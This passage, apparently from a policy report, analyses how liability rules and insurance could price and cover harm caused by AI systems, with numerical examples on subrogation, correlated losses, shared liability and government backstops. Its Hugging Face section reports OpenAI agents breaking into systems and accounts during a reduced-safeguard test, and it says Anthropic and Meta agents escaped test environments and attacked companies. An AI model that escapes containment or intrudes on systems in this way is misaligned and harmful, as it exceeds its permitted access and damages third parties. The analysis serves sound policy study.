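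Geistfeld points out that many victims already have insurance, such as health insurance. If a company's liability insurer also has to pay for their injuries, people pay for cover twice, through their own premiums and through higher product prices. Strict liability would greatly increase this duplication. It might also make products safer, but Geistfeld argues that the public benefits only if the safety gain exceeds the added cost of insurance.

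Suppose a medical AI product injures 1,000 of its users a year, and each needs $50,000 of treatment. Strict liability leads the developer to make the product safer, so it injures only 800. Delivering a dollar of compensation costs another dollar in legal and administrative expenses, and users eventually pay for everything through premiums and prices.

| Yearly cost in $ millions | Victims must prove fault, and can't | Strict liability, no recoveries | Strict liability, health insurers recover in full |
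|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurers' payments | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Developer's compensation payments | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Legal and administrative costs | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Health insurers' recoveries | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Total | 50 | 120 | 80 |

Without subrogation, injured users collect twice, so $40 million of the $120 million goes back to them. Subrogation ends the double payment, but the legal costs remain, and users still pay $30 million more than before. On these assumptions, strict liability with subrogation would have to prevent half of the injuries to break even. If delivering a dollar of compensation cost only 25 cents, preventing a fifth of them would be enough.

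The strength of Geistfeld's objection depends a good deal on how much the claims cost to settle, and bundling them could lower that cost. In the example with 10,000 firms, each insurer spends ten cents for every dollar it expects to recover, not counting the developer's legal costs. The objection is also weaker when victims' losses are uninsured, and the table leaves out pain and lost income.

A cheaper way to stop double payment is to deduct the victim's insurance money from the damages. In the table, the developer would then owe nothing for the treatment and would have no financial reason to make the product safer. In *Tort reform and the theory of coordinating tort and insurance*, Gomez and Penalva (2015) compared this rule with subrogation and with letting victims keep both payments, and found that deduction gives the injurer the least incentive to take care. They also found that, under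 an imperfect system of strict liability, only subrogation gave people the right incentive to buy cover. *Twenty-First-Century Insurance and Loss Distribution in Tort Law* recommends what it calls "full subrogation" to keep the deterrent effect of lawsuits.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue defends strict liability for physical harm for a reason related to the problem of private safety information. Health and disability insurers don't adjust their premiums to the AI products a person uses, so a customer who chooses a dangerous product pays no more for coverage than one who chooses a safe product. If the victims' insurers bore the whole loss, no premium would discourage anyone from making or buying the dangerous product. Logue would leave financial losses from AI advice under more ordinary rules, because much of that risk comes from the market itself.

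His preferred federal scheme would replace state lawsuits over physical harm with fixed benefits and administrative hearings. That could cut the legal costs in the table. It could also remove the chance to obtain a developer's files through a lawsuit, unless the agency running the scheme could demand them itself. Insurers could recover from developers only if the new law allowed it.

Geistfeld's point also applies to a mandate for frontier developers, because some of the money from a compulsory policy would go to health and property insurers that had already paid the victims. The mandate would still hold the developer responsible, but it would leave victims better off only where their existing insurance fell short.

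### Selling claims before anyone is hurt

In 1989, Cooter proposed a market in "unmatured" tort claims, which are rights to sue over accidents that haven't happened yet. One of the 10,000 firms could sell its future claims against the developer, perhaps to its own insurer in return for a lower premium. O'Connell and Beck had made a related proposal in *Overcoming Legal Barriers to the Transfer of Third-Party Tort Claims* (1980), under which the transferred claims would help pay for no-fault insurance.

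Subrogation already resembles selling a claim in advance, since the firm gives up its claim and gets a cheaper policy. But the insurer can normally recover only what it has paid out, and the claim has no separate price that outsiders can see.

A market price could solve the problem of information arriving too late. In the example without a cap, the right to a firm's future claims would be worth about $180 a year if the chance of the loss were 1%, and $540 if it were 3%. If buyers heard rumours of a dangerous new model, the price might rise before anyone was hurt. Buyers would have a financial reason to investigate developers, and a regulator could compare the prices of claims against different developers.

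However, the buyers, like insurers, would lack the developer's test results and a long record of accidents. The price would also reflect expected damages rather than expected harm. With a cap of $1,200, the same claims would be worth only $6 and $18 a year before legal costs, although the models would be just as dangerous.

Cooter himself wrote in 1997 that nobody knew how such markets would work, because the law prohibited them. Marks (2024), in *The Market in Unmatured Tort Claims*, thinks the proposal would need three changes to succeed, the first being that courts set damages at the level that best deters harm. Polinsky and Shavell note that people don't in practice sell their claims as an alternative to subrogation. They think that, besides facing legal barriers, outside buyers would have higher costs than an insurer that already knew about the loss. Outside buyers' incentives would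 also differ, because an investor who owned only claims against a developer would profit from an accident, while an insurer that had to pay the victims first would usually still lose money on it.

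## Pricing and covering harm with many victims and many causes

In the previous section's example, one faulty agent harmed 10,000 firms, and having so many victims made it worthwhile for their insurers to sue. The number of victims would also have made the losses hard to insure, because all the claims would have arrived together. In other accidents, several companies share the blame and some can't pay, or the victims never make a claim. A developer's premium can then rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with how safe its models are.

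### Claims that arrive together

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. The insurer expects 100 claims, or $100 million. How far a real year strays from that average depends on whether the losses are linked. If *n* firms each have a chance *p* of a loss, the variance of the number of claims is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

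where *ρ* is the correlation between any two firms' losses. It is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year is from the average.

If the losses are independent, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation is about 10 claims, or $10 million. If all the firms use one model and a fault in it hits them all at once, the variance is 990,000 and the standard deviation is about $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 million in both cases, but with the shared fault the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Even a correlation *ρ* of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about $100 million, ten times the figure for independent losses.

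Insurers usually deal with uncertainty by selling more policies. With independent losses, the standard deviation is about $1,000 per firm for 10,000 customers and half that for 40,000. Xu and colleagues show that this stops working when one failure can hit every customer. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)(*s* − *i*)²

where *q* is the chance of the shared failure, *s* is the average loss per firm when it happens, and *i* is the average loss per firm when it doesn't. The number of customers has dropped out. In the example, the standard deviation stays at about $99,500 per firm however many policies the insurer sells.

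### What linked losses do to the price

European rules require insurers to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. Suppose premiums pay for the expected claims, investors put up the rest of the required money and charge 8% a year for risking it, and the insurer has no other costs.

| How the 10,000 deployers are exposed | Standard deviation | Claims in a one-in-200 year | Premium per firm |
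|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | $10 million | $127 million | $10,200 |
| Three models with equal shares and independent faults | $570 million | $3.3 billion | $35,900 |
| One model | $1 billion | $10 billion | $89,200 |

Few firms would pay $89,200 to insure an average loss of $10,000. Spreading the deployers over three models cuts the price by more than half, so an insurer has a reason to care which models its customers use, even if all the models are equally safe. The table probably understates the price in the three-model case, because three suppliers account for most real deployments and their models may share weaknesses.

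Firms can also share a weakness unrelated to their choice of model. *Agentic AI and the law* (Artzt and deVadoss) describes a ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig believes an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent got in through a known flaw and unchanged credentials, which many other companies also have. If an agent can repeat such an attack cheaply against thousands of them at once, their losses will be linked even if none of them uses AI.

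The cost of capital also makes it harder to infer risk from premiums. If the developer of the single model cuts the chance of the shared fault from 1% to 0.6%, each deployer's expected loss falls by $4,000 and its premium falls by about $3,700, from $89,200 to $85,500. Deployers still have nearly the right incentive to choose the safer model. But an outsider who saw the premium fall by 4% would be unlikely to guess that the chance of the fault had fallen by 40%.

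If the developer cut the chance further, to 0.4%, the fault would be rarer than one year in 200, and the rule would not require any capital for it. An insurer could charge $4,000, collect $40 million, and have almost nothing to pay the $10 billion of claims when the fault appeared. Unless a regulator noticed the concentration and demanded more capital, the premium would have fallen by 95% because of a threshold in the rules.

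### Limits and exclusions for shared failures

An insurer can reduce the capital it needs by capping what it pays for any single fault. With a $500 million cap, it could charge each firm about $4,500. But each firm would get only $50,000 of its $1 million, and the price would still be about nine times the expected payout.

Insurers could instead exclude failures of the model supplier, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. They add that an insurer can't enforce such an exclusion without logs that show what failed. If a hospital's agent makes a disastrous mistake, the cause might be the model, the hospital's instructions, or both. An insurer that can't tell which may end up paying for the shared failures it meant to exclude.

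Most insurers are clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. But Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that some in the industry were discussing exclusions for events in which one model contributes to losses at many organisations.

Munich Re's aiSure is a milder way to control the problem. The insured company guarantees its AI system's performance to its customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. According to Leung and colleagues, Munich Re limits each guarantee separately, charges by volume, and gets regular reports, so it may notice a cluster of failures early. That should help with a model that slowly gets worse, but it would do little about a fault that hits every customer at once.

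### Which AI threats insurers cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats, such as invented facts and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations.

| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent, so payment depends on disputed wording | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

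The researchers relied on insurers' public statements, including marketing, because the contracts are mostly private, so they treat the 243 as an upper limit. They found several products that cover invented facts, copyright claims and leaks of sensitive information, but none that covers the losses when one model supplier's failure harms many insured firms.

A single deployer might still collect after such a failure, because three of the products neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. If thousands of deployers hold policies like that, insurers could owe billions of dollars for a risk that none of them has priced. Aon's Kevin Kalinich thought insurers could absorb one $400 million loss, and the worst year in the example would be equivalent to 25 such losses at once.

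In a companion study, the researchers matched the same threats to 3,054 publicly reported incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products expressly covered model drift, in which a system's performance slowly decays, but the incidents included no case of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may prefer to cover threats they can measure over threats that happen often. The comparison is limited because gradual declines in a model's performance rarely make the news, and the incident count doesn't include how much each incident cost.

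Some people in the industry think the warnings about AI losses are overblown and partly a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Trout and colleagues, whose report prompted that complaint, provide some evidence for it. They estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they warn that the data are noisy. Such a fall would greatly help an insurer of independent losses, but an insurer of linked losses would still need the same capital for its worst year unless the shared failure became rare enough to ignore.

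### Who pays when several parties are at fault

Suppose an agent causes a $100 million loss. The developer is 40% at fault because it ignored a known defect, and the deployer is 40% at fault because it switched off a safeguard. A user who deliberately misused the agent is 20% at fault, but nobody can trace that person. The deployer is bankrupt and uninsured, while the developer has a policy large enough to cover the whole loss.

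The law could divide responsibility for paying damages in three main ways. Under shared liability, each party owes only its own portion. Under joint liability, the victims can collect full damages from any party at fault, which can then try to recover from the others. Under exclusive liability, one party must pay all the damages, whoever was at fault.

| Rule | Developer's insurer pays | Victims go without |
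|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | $40 million | $60 million |
| Joint liability | $100 million | Nothing |
| Exclusive liability, on the developer | $100 million | Nothing |
| Exclusive liability, on the deployer | Nothing | $100 million |

Joint liability gives the developer's insurer a claim for $60 million against the deployer and the user, but that claim is worthless here. If the deployer had been solvent, the insurer would have recovered $40 million and borne the other $60 million. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, the insurer's expected annual cost is $600,000 with a solvent deployer and $1 million with a bankrupt one. To price the policy correctly, the insurer would have to know the finances of thousands of firms it has never examined.

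This makes the developer's premium a worse guide to its safety, because a developer that sells to large banks would pay less than one that sells an identical model to start-ups. Under shared liability, both developers would pay $400,000, which better reflects their own fault, but many victims would go unpaid.

Shared liability also gives the developer too little reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costing $300,000 a year would halve both the chance of the accident and the developer's premium. It would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year, but under shared liability it would save the developer only $200,000, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Under joint liability with a bankrupt deployer, it would save the developer the full $500,000.

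Joint liability might also lead developers to supervise their customers. A developer could cut its insurer's expected cost from $1 million to $600,000 by refusing to sell to deployers with less than $40 million of insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to examine the deployers they cover. A government that wanted this result could require both developers and high-risk deployers to be insured.

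Exclusive liability on the developer is simpler because victims know whom to sue and only one insurer has to hold capital for the loss. Under joint liability, the developer's insurer and the deployer's insurer might each hold capital for the full $100 million. But a deployer that never has to pay has less reason to keep its safeguards on, unless the developer's insurer can recover what it paid from deployers that behave badly.

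Contracts can change all of this. A developer might promise an indemnity, meaning it will pay certain claims against its customer. Leung and colleagues describe the indemnities that model suppliers offer as narrow, because no supplier wants unlimited responsibility for everything customers build. But an indemnity that covers few kinds of claims can still expose the developer to large payments. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's filing discloses indemnities with no cap. An insurer that looked only at the legal rules would miss such promises.

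American lawmakers haven't settled how to divide liability for harm caused by AI. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's support for using liability to enforce AI safety sets up disputes over who pays. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make the developer liable, however careful it was, when an AI system does something that would be wrongful if a person did it, provided that no user or intermediary intended the act or was negligent. Weil supports this principle in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*

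As Weil describes the bills, they would help victims when nobody else was at fault. In the $100 million example, the deployer was negligent and the user acted deliberately, so the victims would still have to prove that the developer was at fault. They would also need joint liability to collect the bankrupt deployer's share.

### Harm that never becomes a claim

If an AI tax assistant overlooked a deduction and cost each of its 5 million users $40, the total loss would be $200 million. Most users would never notice, and none would hire a lawyer over $40. Insurers can sometimes bundle small losses into one suit, but only losses they have paid for, and hardly anyone buys insurance against losses this small.

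Other victims lose a lot but can't prove what caused their loss. Suppose a region has 10,000 frauds a year, costing victims $20,000 each. Criminals start using an AI model to write more convincing messages, and the number rises to 11,000. The model has contributed to $20 million of extra harm, but no victim knows whether theirs was one of the extra 1,000 cases. The chance that it was is only about 9%, and American courts generally ask victims to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their loss. All 11,000 victims could therefore lose in court, even if the developer had been careless.

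A court could instead award each victim 9% of the loss. The awards would add up to the correct $20 million, but each would be only about $1,800, which might not be worth suing for. If the number of frauds had risen to 21,000, there would be a 52% chance that any given victim's fraud was one of the extra ones. A court that accepted the statistics could then make the developer pay $420 million for all the frauds, although the extra ones cost only $220 million.

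A liability insurer pays only for claims, so its premium leaves out harm that no one claims for. A developer with $10 million of expected claims and no other harm would pay more than one with $6 million of expected claims and $200 million of unclaimed harm. Someone comparing their premiums would conclude that the second developer was safer, and better access to test results wouldn't correct this.

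### Choices that deployers' insurers can't see

Developers know more about their models than insurers do, but deployers also have private information about which model they use, what they use it for, and how closely they supervise it. Suppose half of the 10,000 deployers use a well-tested model with human review and have a 0.5% chance of the $1 million loss. The other half use a cheaper model without human review and have a 1.5% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges each deployer $10,000. If the careful half leave, as the safest developer did in the earlier example, the price for the rest rises to $15,000.

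The insurer may also lose its spread of risks. If all 5,000 remaining firms use the same cheap model, one fault could cost the insurer $5 billion, even though its customers might have looked varied on their application forms, with firms from many industries.

A firm's choice of model can matter a great deal. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The results varied widely even though the models were about equally capable, and the main difference seemed to be their safeguards. An insurer that only asks on its application form whether a company uses AI would miss this difference.

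A deployer can also change models after buying its policy. If switching to a cheaper model saves a fully insured deployer $8,000 a year but adds $10,000 to the expected loss, the deployer keeps the savings and the insurer bears the added loss. The insurer could require notice of any change, but many employees use AI tools without telling their employers. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* recommends that insurers ask how a company finds such tools. Leung and colleagues found no product that expressly covers this unauthorised use, and several that exclude it.

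These problems will matter for products such as Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. The policy goes on sale on January 1, 2027, and will cover both the policyholder's own losses and claims by others, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. An insurer can't afford to inspect thousands of small customers closely. If its screening questions are too easy, the policy will appeal most to firms that let agents do the riskiest work.

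The hidden choices of developers and deployers can also combine. Suppose a developer knows that its model sometimes confuses dates, and a hospital uses that model to schedule surgery. The hospital's insurer may not know about the defect, and even an honest hospital couldn't report it if the developer had never disclosed it. The developer's insurer, in turn, may not know that the hospital uses the model. This also affects the developer's premium, because deployers with risky plans will tend to buy from whichever developer asks the fewest questions.

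### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking abilities, which OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards.

Several parties were harmed or put at risk. OpenAI's agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal data and some credentials, and Weil expects the clean-up to be costly. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that the agents had also taken over some Hugging Face users' accounts as early as May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they also entered the account of a customer of the cloud company Modal. Reuters says the incident caused no reported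 damage, but Hugging Face's staff still had to investigate and repair their systems.

OpenAI is the obvious defendant and can afford to pay, but Hugging Face would probably have to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent. If a human employee had broken in as part of the job, OpenAI would generally be liable without proof that it had supervised the employee badly. Weil explains that this rule doesn't extend to AI systems, and that the main federal hacking law applies to intentional access.

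Lawyers disagree about how strong that claim would be. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* argues that running a hacking test with safeguards off and inadequate containment begins to look like a failure to take reasonable care. Weil thinks it isn't clear that OpenAI acted unreasonably, given what it knew and the benefits of testing a less restricted model. He would make frontier developers strictly liable, as the law does for people who keep wild animals, because serious danger can remain even when a developer is careful.

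A California law prevents OpenAI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but claimants would still have to prove negligence. OpenAI might blame weaknesses in other companies' software or in Hugging Face's defences. If a court accepted that argument, the choice between shared and joint liability would determine how much OpenAI's insurer paid.

The attacker could easily have remained unidentified. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still couldn't identify the model. OpenAI learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. If OpenAI hadn't then come forward, nobody could have made a claim against it, and its insurer's records would have shown no loss.

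Several kinds of insurance might respond to the breach, depending on the wording of each policy.

| Policyholder | Policy | What it might pay for | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Cyber | Investigation, recovery and lost business | Whether an autonomous agent's act triggers the cover |
| Affected account holders | Cyber | Their own investigation and recovery | Whether their losses exceed the deductible |
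| OpenAI | Cyber, or technology errors and omissions | Claims by Hugging Face and account holders | Whether the policy covers harm from internal tests |
| OpenAI | General liability | Injury or damage to physical property | Nobody has reported either |
| OpenAI's executives | Directors and officers | Claims against them personally | Exclusions for AI or deliberate wrongdoing |

Hugging Face's own cyber policy is the most likely to pay, because for the company the incident was an ordinary outside intrusion. The insurer QBE told Reuters that its cyber policies continue to cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Insurers are also studying whether executives' policies would cover lawsuits against Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic over their models' behaviour, according to 金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), a Chinese summary of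 a Financial Times report.

The first lawsuit over the breach would add little to the claims records for these policies. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on September 29. LASST argues that OpenAI pushes the costs of unsafe decisions onto others, including the work of responding to the incident, which is close to a complaint about diffuse harm. But LASST asked for a court order restricting OpenAI's conduct, and such an order doesn't produce damages for an insurer to pay, so OpenAI's insurer might owe legal costs at most.

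LASST also alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. A victim seeking money might hesitate to copy that argument, because liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and proving it could remove the insurance that would have paid the claim. Losing that insurance could matter a great deal in a claim against a small developer, which may be unable to pay the damages itself, though it matters little in a claim against OpenAI.

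Hugging Face didn't seem inclined to sue when Weil wrote about the breach. If it never does, a premium based only on past claims won't reflect the event, even though an underwriter could learn a lot from it about how OpenAI contains its models. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by AI agents. Most of those will probably never lead to a claim.

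Weil worries most about the damage the same kind of escape could have done to critical infrastructure. He suggests that courts add punitive damages in cases like this one, in proportion to the uninsurable risk the developer took. Suppose one escape in a thousand would cause $100 billion of harm, and the developer and its insurers could pay only $40 billion of it. Averaged over a thousand escapes, the unpaid $60 billion comes to $60 million per escape. A court could add that amount to the damages for an ordinary escape, which would give the developer a reason to prevent the rare disaster.

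The court would have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand chance, the same estimate that insurers struggle to make. California also doesn't allow insurance to pay punitive damages, so the developer would pay the full cost itself, but its premium wouldn't reflect that cost.

### Test incidents and outside contractors

Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents, like OpenAI's, had escaped controlled test environments and attacked companies. Reuters says that none of these incidents caused reported damage. Some of the test incidents in 2026 involved Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for developers. The attacked companies were the immediate victims, as in the Hugging Face case, and they might be able to sue the contractor as well as the developer.

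Suppose an AI agent causes $20 million of damage during a test. A court finds the contractor 75% at fault for setting up the test badly and the developer 25% at fault for not checking it. The contractor and its insurer can pay only $5 million. Under shared liability, the developer pays $5 million and the victims are left $10 million short. Under joint liability, the victims receive the full $20 million and the developer or its insurer pays $15 million of it. An indemnity in the contract between the developer and the contractor might again change who bears the loss.

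The contractor's errors and omissions policy seems a natural source of payment, since the contractor sells testing as a service. The developer's policy might also apply, and each insurer could argue that the other should pay first. The victims' cyber insurers would probably pay before that dispute ended, and could then try to recover the money from the contractor and the developer.

A contractor that works for several developers can also link their losses. If it used the same faulty test environment for three of them, all three could have incidents in the same month, even if their models had nothing in common. A mutual that covered all the frontier developers, as some supporters of a mandate prefer, would then have three claims, while an insurer that covered only one of the three would have one. The mutual would therefore need to examine the contractors as well as the developers, which it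 might do more cheaply than several competing insurers could.

Most AI rules apply once a developer releases a model to outsiders, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. An insurance mandate that began at public release would not cover this breach or similar ones, even if the insurer knew everything about the models that customers could buy. Weil argues that a developer should need insurance from the time it first uses a model internally, and perhaps earlier.

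## Losses larger than insurers can pay

Even if a government required a developer to buy a liability policy with no limit, the insurer couldn't pay out more than it owns. Like a developer, an insurer is judgment-proof for losses beyond its assets. Suppose an insurer with $20 billion covers two developers, each with a 0.1% chance a year of causing a disaster. The first developer's disaster would cost $25 billion and the second's would cost $2 trillion. The insurer would lose $20 billion in either case, so its expected cost is $20 million a year for each developer. But the expected harm is $25 million a year from the first and $2 billion a year from the second.

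The insurer also has little reason to care how bad a disaster could get. If the second developer halved its chance of disaster, the expected harm would fall by $1 billion a year, but the premium would fall by only $10 million. If it instead cut the potential damage from $2 trillion to $200 billion, the premium wouldn't change. An insurer with only $5 billion could promise the same cover for $5 million. The European capital rule from the previous section wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't account for events rarer than one year in 200.

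Weil accepts this and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He replies that the precautions insurers do reward, such as better security against model theft and closer monitoring of agents, mostly reduce the extreme risks too. That is plausible, but in the example the insurer would pay at most $10 million for a precaution worth $1 billion to the public.

Nobody knows exactly how much insurers could cover. In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that policies topped out at about $10 billion, though his own paper had assumed $1 trillion. Trout later estimated $20 billion. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when weighing safety rules, so $10 billion corresponds to roughly 1,000 deaths.

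Several proposals try to deal with the losses above that level.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who has a reason to watch the developer | Whose private information affects the price | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal charge on the whole industry | Every company in it, up to a cap | The other companies, weakly | Nobody's | Nuclear power, but no accident has triggered the charge |
| Shared residual liability | The developer's rivals | The rivals | The rivals', if they form a mutual | Similar funds exist for failed insurers |
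| Free government backstop | Taxpayers | Insurers, for the part they still cover | The insurers' | Terrorism |
| Government indemnity with fees based on risk | The government, using developers' fees | Experts who answer a survey | Developers' and experts', if they answer honestly | The fee system is untried |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Investors | The developer's, if it discloses it | Hurricanes and earthquakes |
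| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer, before any catastrophe | Victims' lawyers | The developer's, if a lawsuit uncovers it | Untried for this purpose |

### The nuclear industry's shared fund

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear companies can owe the public after an accident. In return, reactor owners accept all the liability and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

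Compensation for a nuclear accident comes in two layers. Each reactor site must have $500 million of private liability cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. For example, if an accident cost $4.3 billion, the owners would owe $3.8 billion, or $40 million per reactor.

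The second layer could provide about $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5% would bring the two layers to about $16.3 billion (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025). That total is the cap on the industry's liability for one incident, and Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond it. Each owner pays at most $24,714,000 per reactor per year (Federal Register, 2023), so victims of the worst accidents could wait about seven years for all the money.

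The first layer has a good record. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has needed the second layer, so we don't know whether the owners would pay promptly for an accident at another owner's plant.

The first layer is also cheap, with an average premium in 2025 of about $1.5 million per site, or 0.3% of the cover. At that rate, a $20 billion AI policy would cost $60 million a year instead of the $400 million in the earlier estimate. But an AI insurer would probably charge more, because it would lack the decades of experience that nuclear insurers have with reactors.

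Critics call the cap a subsidy because it shields the industry from the full cost of a major accident. Public damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster have exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and that high only because three reactors were involved. Supporters reply that the scheme guarantees victims money they might get much later, or not at all, through ordinary lawsuits.

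Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends capping frontier AI developers' liability because bankruptcy already limits what they can pay. If the law set the cap well above a developer's own means and required the developer to buy insurance, more money would be at stake than before. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less. But he later thought commercial insurers could cover only $20 billion, so someone else would have to provide the other $180 billion.

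A copy of the nuclear scheme wouldn't reveal which developers are safe, since owners pay the same amount for every reactor in the second layer. The nuclear scheme also gives each owner only a weak reason to watch the others, because one reactor bears about 1% of the excess. AI developers would have a stronger reason because there are so few of them. If six split $80 billion equally, each would owe about $13.3 billion. But some might be unable to pay, which would leave the others owing even more.

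### Making rivals pay for a failed developer

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay all the damages it owes, its rivals should pay the rest. Friedman modelled the proposal on the state associations that make surviving insurers pay the claims of failed insurers' customers.

The scheme would change the incentives in the earlier example of a developer with $10 billion and a 0.1% chance a year of causing $50 billion of harm. A precaution costing $20 million a year would halve that chance but save the developer only $5 million. If its rivals owed the other $40 billion, the precaution would save them another $20 million. The rivals could pay $15 million towards it and still be $5 million better off.

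With five equal rivals, though, each would save only $4 million, so none would pay the $15 million alone and each would prefer that the others pay. Friedman expects developers to solve this by agreeing on common safety practices, sharing safety tools, or forming a mutual. Many large American law firms jointly own mutuals even though they compete for clients. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption so that developers wouldn't fear prosecution for cooperating.

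Companies can discipline one another effectively. According to Trout, the body through which reactor owners inspect one another's plants once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by sharing warnings the two executives had ignored with the utility's board and the federal regulator. But public distrust of nuclear power and the threat of stricter regulation also pushed the owners to cooperate, so the episode is weak evidence of what shared liability would achieve on its own.

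A developer might take more risks if it knew that rivals would pay for part of a disaster. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge the rivals only after the developer has spent everything it has. The developer would then be no more reckless than it is today, because victims already bear the losses it can't pay. He also worries that bankruptcy could destroy a company that was about to make a safety breakthrough, or put its technology in worse hands. He therefore considers charging rivals earlier and treating their payments as a loan to the developer.

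Each rival's share would depend on a formula for riskiness that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Under such a formula, a careful developer would owe as much as a reckless one of the same size. Private safety information could affect the price only if the developers formed a mutual insurer and let it inspect them, which they might resist because they compete. The scheme also works only if the rivals are solvent, but a disaster large enough to bankrupt one developer could easily reduce the others' revenue and share prices.

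### Government backstops

A government usually pays the largest share of these losses. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the federal government shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks, and total insurance payouts are limited to $100 billion a year. Weil suggests a similar backstop for AI, in which the government would promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover, and notes that Congress could choose a different limit.

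If the government covers losses above what insurers can pay and charges nothing for it, premiums leave out part of the risk. Suppose a $100 billion disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and insurers would pay the first $20 billion. Taxpayers would then bear an expected cost of $80 million a year. The developer would pay nothing for that part of the risk and would have no financial reason to reduce it.

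*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that taxpayers already bear much of the cost of losses larger than insurers can pay, because a government can't convincingly promise to refuse help to the victims of a major disaster or to let a critical industry collapse. A formal government insurance programme lets it collect some money before a disaster happens.

Terrorism insurance is a poor guide to how such a programme would affect safety. Cheap insurance could make an AI accident more likely, but it can't make a terrorist attack more likely, because the owner of an office tower doesn't carry out the attack. A backstop for AI would therefore need to charge developers according to their risk, and the government would lack the same information as insurers.

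### A government fee based on experts' answers

Trout proposes a compulsory programme in which developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power. The government would agree to pay for disasters that no insurer could cover. A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its probability in a yearly survey. If the probability was 0.1% and the harm $2 trillion, the fee for that risk could be $2 billion. Because developers would pay beforehand, the fee could encourage them to guard against even a catastrophe too large for anyone, including the government, to pay for afterwards.

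Governments have charged for indemnities before, but crudely. Trout says that American nuclear operators paid a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more carefully did not lower their fees.

His survey would reward honest answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method from Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004). Ordinary forecasting contests pay people once the outcome is known, but experts have little interest in a reward that would arrive after a catastrophe, as Lehmann points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). The truth serum scores experts using only the survey answers, so the government can pay them at once.

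Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. An answer then earns

ln(*x*/*y*)

where *x* is the share of respondents who gave that answer and *y* is the average share they predicted (a geometric mean). An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted and loses points if it is less common. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

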